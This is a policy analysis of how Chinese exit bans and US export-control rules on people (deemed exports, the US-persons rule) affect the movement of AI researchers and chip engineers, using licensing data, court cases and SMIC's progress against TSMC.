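
### The exit rules of September 2026

Premier Li Qiang signed a new regulation on entering and leaving China, which the government published on 31 July 2026. The clause that matters most to AI researchers, in Article 4, lets the Ministry of Commerce or another central department bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they break the rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The other bans in the article last six months to three years, but this one has no fixed length.

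The department that imposes the ban must tell the person in writing why it did so and how to challenge it, unless giving notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could cover most cases involving advanced AI.

AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes the changes as sweeping. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read them more narrowly. They say that nobody can be barred from leaving just because of their job or employer, and that the regulation does not generally require people to seek approval. They also distinguish between an employer holding travel documents, which is an internal matter, and a legal ban that border officers enforce. On this reading, the regulation is not the basis for the passport collections reported at DeepSeek and elsewhere. Article 4 does not mention the relatives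 of people who break the rules, so the reported controls on families must have another basis.

The distinction hardly helps an engineer whose employer holds her passport. The legal ban could also cover more than it first appears to, because a company can export technology without shipping anything. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as a controlled transfer. They single out staff who leave for foreign competitors and core teams that relocate abroad. An engineer at Alibaba who accepted a job at Google could therefore face questions about the technical knowledge she was taking with her.

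The article requires a violation. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, reads it more broadly, as a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's founders even where nobody has broken a specific export rule. The founders were questioned about foreign investment, so the article would cover them only if officials decided that moving the company had also broken rules on technology exports. The ban also came six months before the regulation took effect, so it must have rested on older powers, probably the 2013 law that the regulation implements.

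### Would the limits put people off returning?

Suppose Lin has worked for an American AI company for ten years and has a green card when Alibaba offers her a team of her own. Without exit limits, she could try the job for two years and go back to California if she disliked it. Under the reported controls, she might need permission even to visit friends there. Green card holders can also lose the right to live in the United States after a long absence, so a ban on leaving China could take away her option of returning to her American career.

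The technology clause in Article 4 covers only Chinese citizens, so it would not apply to her if she had become an American citizen. Chinese law also lets the authorities stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case. Even so, the clause gives researchers who are thinking of returning a reason to naturalise first, or to ask for a post in a Chinese company's foreign office.

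The limits probably keep some senior people in China who would otherwise have left. They probably also make returning less attractive to senior people abroad, who would be covered as soon as they arrived. And they may encourage ambitious graduates to leave before they become important enough to restrict, a risk that Bloomberg also raised, according to InternetUA.

No study has measured any of these effects. The total number of researchers in China will probably change little, since about 10,400 of the 2025 NeurIPS authors worked there and the reported controls cover senior staff at a limited number of companies. The effect on the few people companies most want to bring home could be much larger. The moves of Yang, Wu and Yao do not show the effect of the 2026 controls on private companies, because all three moved before the controls began. Better evidence will come from the next senior researchers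 who leave American laboratories for Chinese employers, and from whether they work in Beijing or Singapore.

American policy partly offsets the deterrent effect of China's travel limits. Many Chinese researchers in the United States are wary of going abroad because officials might not let them back in, according to Metz and Tan. Someone without a green card may have to choose between an American job that makes it risky to visit parents in China and a Chinese job that makes it hard to attend a conference in America.

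## Chip design and manufacturing: export rules that apply to people

China's exit limits restrict where its AI researchers can go. In the chip industry, American law treats engineers' knowledge as something a country can export, and restricts both what companies may show their foreign staff and which Chinese factories Americans may help.

Designing chips and making them are separate trades, often done by different companies. Engineers at Nvidia and AMD decide how a processor should divide up its calculations, describe the circuits in code, test them in simulation and turn them into a layout of billions of transistors. The finished design is a set of files. A manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC then builds the chip on silicon discs in a factory called a fab, through hundreds of steps that add and etch very thin layers of material.

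Chip design and manufacturing both depend on experience that is hard to write down. Designers have to judge which parts of a chip are likely to fail before it is made, because fixing a mistake afterward can take months and cost millions of dollars. Process engineers tune machines whose settings affect one another, and they learn from years of spoiled wafers which setting to suspect when defects rise. Designers can work anywhere with a computer and the right software, so China acquired much of its design skill in the Shanghai offices of American companies. Much of its manufacturing skill came from people who had worked in foreign fabs, because process engineers have to learn at the machines.

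### How much the American industry depends on foreigners

Foreign-born people made up 33% of the American semiconductor workforce in 2022, according to CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). Among the industry's engineers and software developers, 22% were not citizens. An older CSET study, *The Chipmakers*, puts the foreign-born share of high-skilled chip workers at about 40%. The most common country of birth for these foreign-born workers was India, followed by China.

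Universities depend on foreigners even more. Karsten and Koslosky report that international students earned six in ten advanced degrees in chip-related engineering and computing. They give the year as 2024, but the page they cite dates from October 2023, so the figure must describe an earlier year. In electrical engineering, the subject closest to chip design, the National Foundation for American Policy found that 74% of full-time graduate students in 2019 were international.

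The consultancy McKinsey forecasts that the chip industry will be short between 127,000 and 157,000 workers by 2030, according to *National Network for Microelectronics Education Announces Inaugural Industry Advisory Committee*, from the trade association SEMI. According to *157,000 workers short* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the forecast is that companies will need about 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians. McKinsey is therefore assuming that current training will supply only 32,000 to 62,000 people.

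Such forecasts vary widely. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association expected a shortfall of 67,000 workers by 2030, according to EMSNow's *America Faces Significant Shortage of Tech Workers in Semiconductor Industry*. McKinsey's *Seeking wafer makers* had earlier estimated 59,000 to 146,000 by 2029. All these forecasts depend on companies finishing the fabs they have announced, and the industry has an interest in high estimates because it wants subsidies and visas.

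A shortage of technicians looks doubtful. Karsten and Koslosky found only 3,441 advertisements for fab production jobs between January 2023 and April 2025, and a sizable share of surveyed graduates from a ten-day technician course in Arizona were still looking for work. A shortage of engineers is more credible. Nearly three quarters of employers in the McKinsey study reported significant difficulty hiring them, and an engineer new to the industry needs one to two years of extra training. Industry participants at a CSET round table in May 2025 worried less about technicians than about people with advanced degrees, whom immigration rules were making harder to hire. The proposed H-1B and OPT fees would apply to many of the same people.

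### When showing someone a drawing counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of technology with military uses. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own building, the law "deems" this an export to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) sets out how the rule works. Suppose the company wants to hire Lin, who is still a Chinese citizen:

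1. The company looks up the technology on the government's control list. Technology here means the information needed to develop, make, use or repair an item. Source code counts, but the compiled version that a computer runs does not.
2. It checks Lin's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If she had become Canadian, she would count as Canadian, whereas the green-card queue would still treat her as Chinese.
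3. It asks whether sending the same information to China would require a licence. If not, she can start work.
4. If so, it must get a licence from BIS before she sees the information. BIS normally consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

While it waits for a license, the company can give Lin other work and keep her away from the controlled files. Deliberately breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The company won't need a license once Lin has a green card, but she may wait years for one. The 22% of engineers who are not citizens include green-card holders, so the rule can affect only a smaller share.

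The rule has a large exception for foreign staff in the United States, whom BIS exempted from its October 2022 controls on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Lin could work on an AI processor in California without a licence under those controls, but her employer would need one to send the same technology to a colleague in Shanghai. Older controls on other chip technology still apply to her. The exception makes offshoring after a visa refusal harder, because an engineer whom the company moves to Shanghai loses access to some of the technology they could have seen in California.

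The department's inspector general, its internal auditor, objected that Chinese engineers could pass this knowledge to China. BIS asked for public comments and kept the exception after companies wrote that licensing would hinder recruitment and force them to take experienced staff off projects. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), officials judged that access to foreign talent helped national security more than the risk of leaks harmed it. The auditors did not dispute that judgement, but they found that BIS had no programme to check whether companies' safeguards worked.

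The officials' case is strong if most of these engineers stay, as most Chinese doctoral graduates do. The auditors' complaint matters most for the minority who leave. If Lin moved to a Shanghai chip company and used her old employer's designs there, she would be exporting them illegally, but BIS would be unlikely to notice.

### How long a licence takes

The law gives BIS 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. Within that time, BIS has nine days to pass it to other departments, which then have 30 days to respond, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

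Average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 62 days in 2025. Senators cited this increase in a letter released in July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), in which they accused the Bureau of Industry and Security of slowing approvals "to a trickle" after the Commerce Department lost about a fifth of its staff. But the average was already 60 days in 2024, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*, so nearly all of the increase came before President Trump returned to office.

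The average also hides the worst delays, because it covers only applications BIS has finished. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, down from 37,943 in fiscal 2023. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026), a survey of 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, found that 31% had licences pending for one to two years.

These figures cover every kind of licence, and BIS does not publish a separate average for foreign staff. The best evidence on hiring comes from the same survey, in which seven of 20 companies (35%) reported delays in deemed-export licences. Some of the seven described unjustified refusals and trouble recruiting foreigners. The council represents businesses that trade with China and want faster licences, and seven companies are too few to show how common the problem is.

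The average two-month wait is a nuisance to a large company, which can usually find Lin other work, but a start-up with a single product may have nothing else for her to do. If her licence took a year, she would use a third of her OPT before starting the job she was hired to do. The start-up could avoid that risk by hiring a citizen or green-card holder instead, and licensing statistics would not include that decision.

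### The rule on US persons

The controls of October 2022 included a second rule about people, aimed at Americans who worked in China's chip industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the controls on 7 October, and this rule took effect five days later. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a "US person" needs a licence to support the development or production of chips at an advanced Chinese fab. According to *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates, the rule applies even if no American product is involved, and similar limits had previously applied only to help with weapons of mass destruction.

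Whether someone needs a licence depends on three things:

- **The person.** US persons include citizens, green-card holders and protected persons such as refugees, wherever they live, and anyone located in the United States.
- **The factory.** The rule covers fabs that make processors at about 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers.
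- **The work.** Support includes delivering or servicing equipment and materials, or authorising someone else to do so.

Lin, a Chinese citizen working in Texas, can fall under both American rules at once. She counts as a foreign person when her employer shows her controlled technology, and as a US person if she advises a Chinese fab by video call, because she is in the United States. If she moved back to Shanghai permanently, she would stop being a US person unless she had a green card or US citizenship.

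### Who left and who changed citizenship

Many senior people in China's chip industry had worked in America, gained citizenship and then gone home. The Wall Street Journal found 43 executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They included chief executives and chairmen, according to Geek News Central's *American Executives Working in China Affected by U.S. Chip Restrictions* (2022). Gordon (2022) wrote in Fortune's *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* that the rule could affect hundreds of people. The toolmaker Piotech had at least four executives who were American citizens, according to Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S*.

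The American equipment suppliers reacted first. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research stopped servicing Chinese customers and withdrew their American staff, according to the trade site Evertiq. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, suspended their American employees' work, according to Mezha.Media. Losing service engineers probably hurt the fabs more than losing executives, because fabs need people to install and repair their machines every week.

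Americans also reportedly resigned from the memory makers YMTC and CXMT and from two other Chinese chip organisations. An account by the research company IDTechEx, published in Semiconductor Digest, described a wave of mass withdrawals but gave no number. Within weeks, BIS clarified that the rule was narrower than many lawyers had feared, and TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* concluded that it would affect fewer people than expected. In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries. After that, the rule applied mainly to Americans employed by Chinese companies.

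Two senior technical staff at the toolmaker AMEC resigned to comply with the rule, reducing its core technical team from nine to seven, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. But AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, an American citizen who had worked at Intel, Applied Materials and Lam Research, stayed as chairman and chief executive. AMEC's 2024 annual report later listed him as a Chinese national. Other Chinese Americans also reportedly gave up their American citizenship, but nobody has published a count.

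Executives like Yin had taken American citizenship to secure their place in the United States. Under the rule, they could lose their jobs in China because of that citizenship, a risk no visa policy had created. The rule may have reduced the influence and information the United States had through such people, since someone who gives up citizenship is no longer subject to the rule.

### Founders from the Shanghai offices

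Many of the people who built China's AI-chip design companies learned chip design while working in China for American companies, so neither rule could do much about them. AMD opened a research centre in Shanghai in 2006, and Nvidia also employed engineers there.

| Company | Founded | Where its leaders had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 2016 | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Enflame | 2018 | AMD |
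| Biren | 2019 | SenseTime, a Chinese AI company; AMD's Shanghai research centre |
| Moore Threads | 2020 | Nvidia's China business |
| MetaX | 2020 | AMD |

These companies were in business before October 2022, and an engineer who moved from AMD's Shanghai office to MetaX stayed in Shanghai. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

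The founders probably brought less American design skill with them than their careers suggest. Zhang Jianzhong of Moore Threads had run Nvidia's sales and business in China, so he knew the customers and engineers better than the circuits. A new company also needs hundreds of ordinary designers, whose careers are much less public. An AMD or Nvidia background was not essential, since two brothers from a state research institute started Cambricon.

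American restrictions affected these companies through manufacturing instead. Their best designs needed TSMC's factories, which the October 2022 controls largely closed to advanced Chinese AI chips. A year later BIS put Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List. They then had to compete for scarce capacity at Chinese fabs, so manufacturing became the main limit on Chinese AI chips.

### Engineers from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

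The US-persons rule does not apply to engineers from Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands who have no green card, and these places have more experience of advanced chip manufacturing than the United States. China's most influential recruit was probably Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who had moved to Samsung. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which began producing 14-nanometre chips two years later.

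Since 2022, anyone who passes Taiwan's core technologies to China can face up to 12 years in prison. That year, investigators were looking into about 100 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. In July 2026, prosecutors brought what they called the first case over core technology linked to China. According to *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026), they accuse a former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 documents in 2023 and 2024 and planning a chip-materials analysis company in China with a partner from Hong Kong, who has since died. Prosecutors are seeking a seven-year sentence. TSMC discovered the copying itself and says it recovered everything.

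Chen (2026) reports in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, from the trade newspaper Digitimes, that four former TSMC employees are among the accused, while other accounts describe only the deputy manager. James (2026) reports in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* that the investigation grew out of an inquiry into a spy network with alleged links to the Chinese military.

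South Korea's cases concern memory chips. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking technology to CXMT. In 2026 another former employee, an engineer who had spent almost three decades at Samsung, testified that CXMT had relied on leaked Samsung technology to save years of research (TechSpot, *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*, 2026). The engineer had inside knowledge, but a witness in a criminal case may have reasons to emphasize other people's part in it.

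Micron, the largest American memory maker, has made similar claims in a lawsuit against YMTC. It says YMTC hired Micron engineers, some of whom hid their new jobs on LinkedIn, and then patented Micron's technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron lawsuit claims Chinese memory maker YMTC poached its engineers*, YMTC used those patents to win an injunction against Micron in Germany.

China's most ambitious recruitment was of engineers from ASML, whose extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. China began recruiting these engineers in 2019, with signing bonuses like those of the Qiming programme. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that could generate the right light but had not yet made a working chip.

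Court cases are a poor measure of how much skill reached China, because they include only people whom an employer or prosecutor caught, not the larger number who changed jobs legally. An engineer who takes no documents still brings 20 years of judgement about which problems are worth solving. The criminal law that punishes the copying of 21 files can't stop a manager like Liang from using his experience.

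### Did the personnel rules slow China down?

In October 2022 many commentators expected the rule to severely damage China's chip industry. *US persons rule 'paralyzes' China but will help Taiwan curb poaching*, an opinion piece reposted on SemiWiki, compared it to the Soviet Union's withdrawal of its nuclear scientists from China in 1960. China tested an atomic bomb four years after that withdrawal, so the comparison is less encouraging for Washington than the author intended.

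The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed early success in its *FY 2023 Annual Report*, which states that China's main chipmakers scaled back their development and production plans after the controls. This is plausible, and YMTC reportedly cut staff early in 2023. But BIS introduced limits on machines, chips and people in the same week, and added YMTC to the Entity List two months later. The slowdown fits the combined effect of these measures, so it doesn't show how much the limits on people contributed. Fabs that couldn't buy new machines also had less need for Americans to service them.

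The dates when SMIC first made each generation of processor are a better guide to the longer term. The table compares them with TSMC's.

| Generation | TSMC's first production | SMIC's first production | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | about 2021 | 3 |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | about 2025 | 5 |

The last row makes SMIC look better than it was. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found in December 2025 that SMIC's newest process came close to 5 nanometres but fit in fewer transistors than TSMC's. SMIC had therefore been catching up before the controls and fell further behind afterwards, most likely because it lacked the EUV machines that TSMC used for its 5-nanometre chips. Americans working at SMIC could not have made up for the missing machines, so the personnel rule can explain only a small part of the wider gap.

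The setback appears to have been shorter in memory chips. By early 2025 YMTC was selling storage chips with about 270 layers, close to the leading foreign makers, little more than two years after its American staff and suppliers' engineers had left. The rule may have delayed this progress, but it did not cripple the company for long.

Others claim that the restrictions sped up China's replacement of foreign expertise. The best evidence comes from toolmakers. Between 2022 and 2024 AMEC's revenue rose from 4.7 billion to 9.1 billion yuan, and Piotech's from 1.7 billion to 4.1 billion, although both had relied on executives with American passports. But Chinese fabs bought more domestic machines because they feared losing access to foreign ones, which is an effect of the equipment controls. The growth shows at most that the personnel rule did not cripple either company.

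The recruitment of foreign engineers is weaker evidence that the personnel rule sped up replacement, because most of it happened before October 2022, when the rule was issued. Liang joined SMIC in 2017, the campaign to recruit ASML's engineers began in 2019, and CXMT was already making memory chips that year. The alleged copying at TSMC happened after the rule, but one case is not enough to show that Chinese companies were replacing the Americans they had lost. Beijing had decided to reduce its dependence on foreign chips well before the rule, which gave it one more reason to do so.

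Gaps in the machine controls also make it harder to judge the personnel rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment to a listed company. If SMIC still had American machines, its progress after 2022 does not measure how well it managed without American expertise.

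The US-persons rule probably delayed the Chinese memory makers by months, mostly because they suddenly lost service engineers, and had little effect on the most advanced processors. The supply of other foreign engineers always limited the rule's reach. In a 2026 report, BIS complained that American controls on chipmaking equipment still don't match those of allied countries. As long as they don't, a Chinese fab that loses an American engineer may be able to hire a Dutch, Japanese or Korean one instead.
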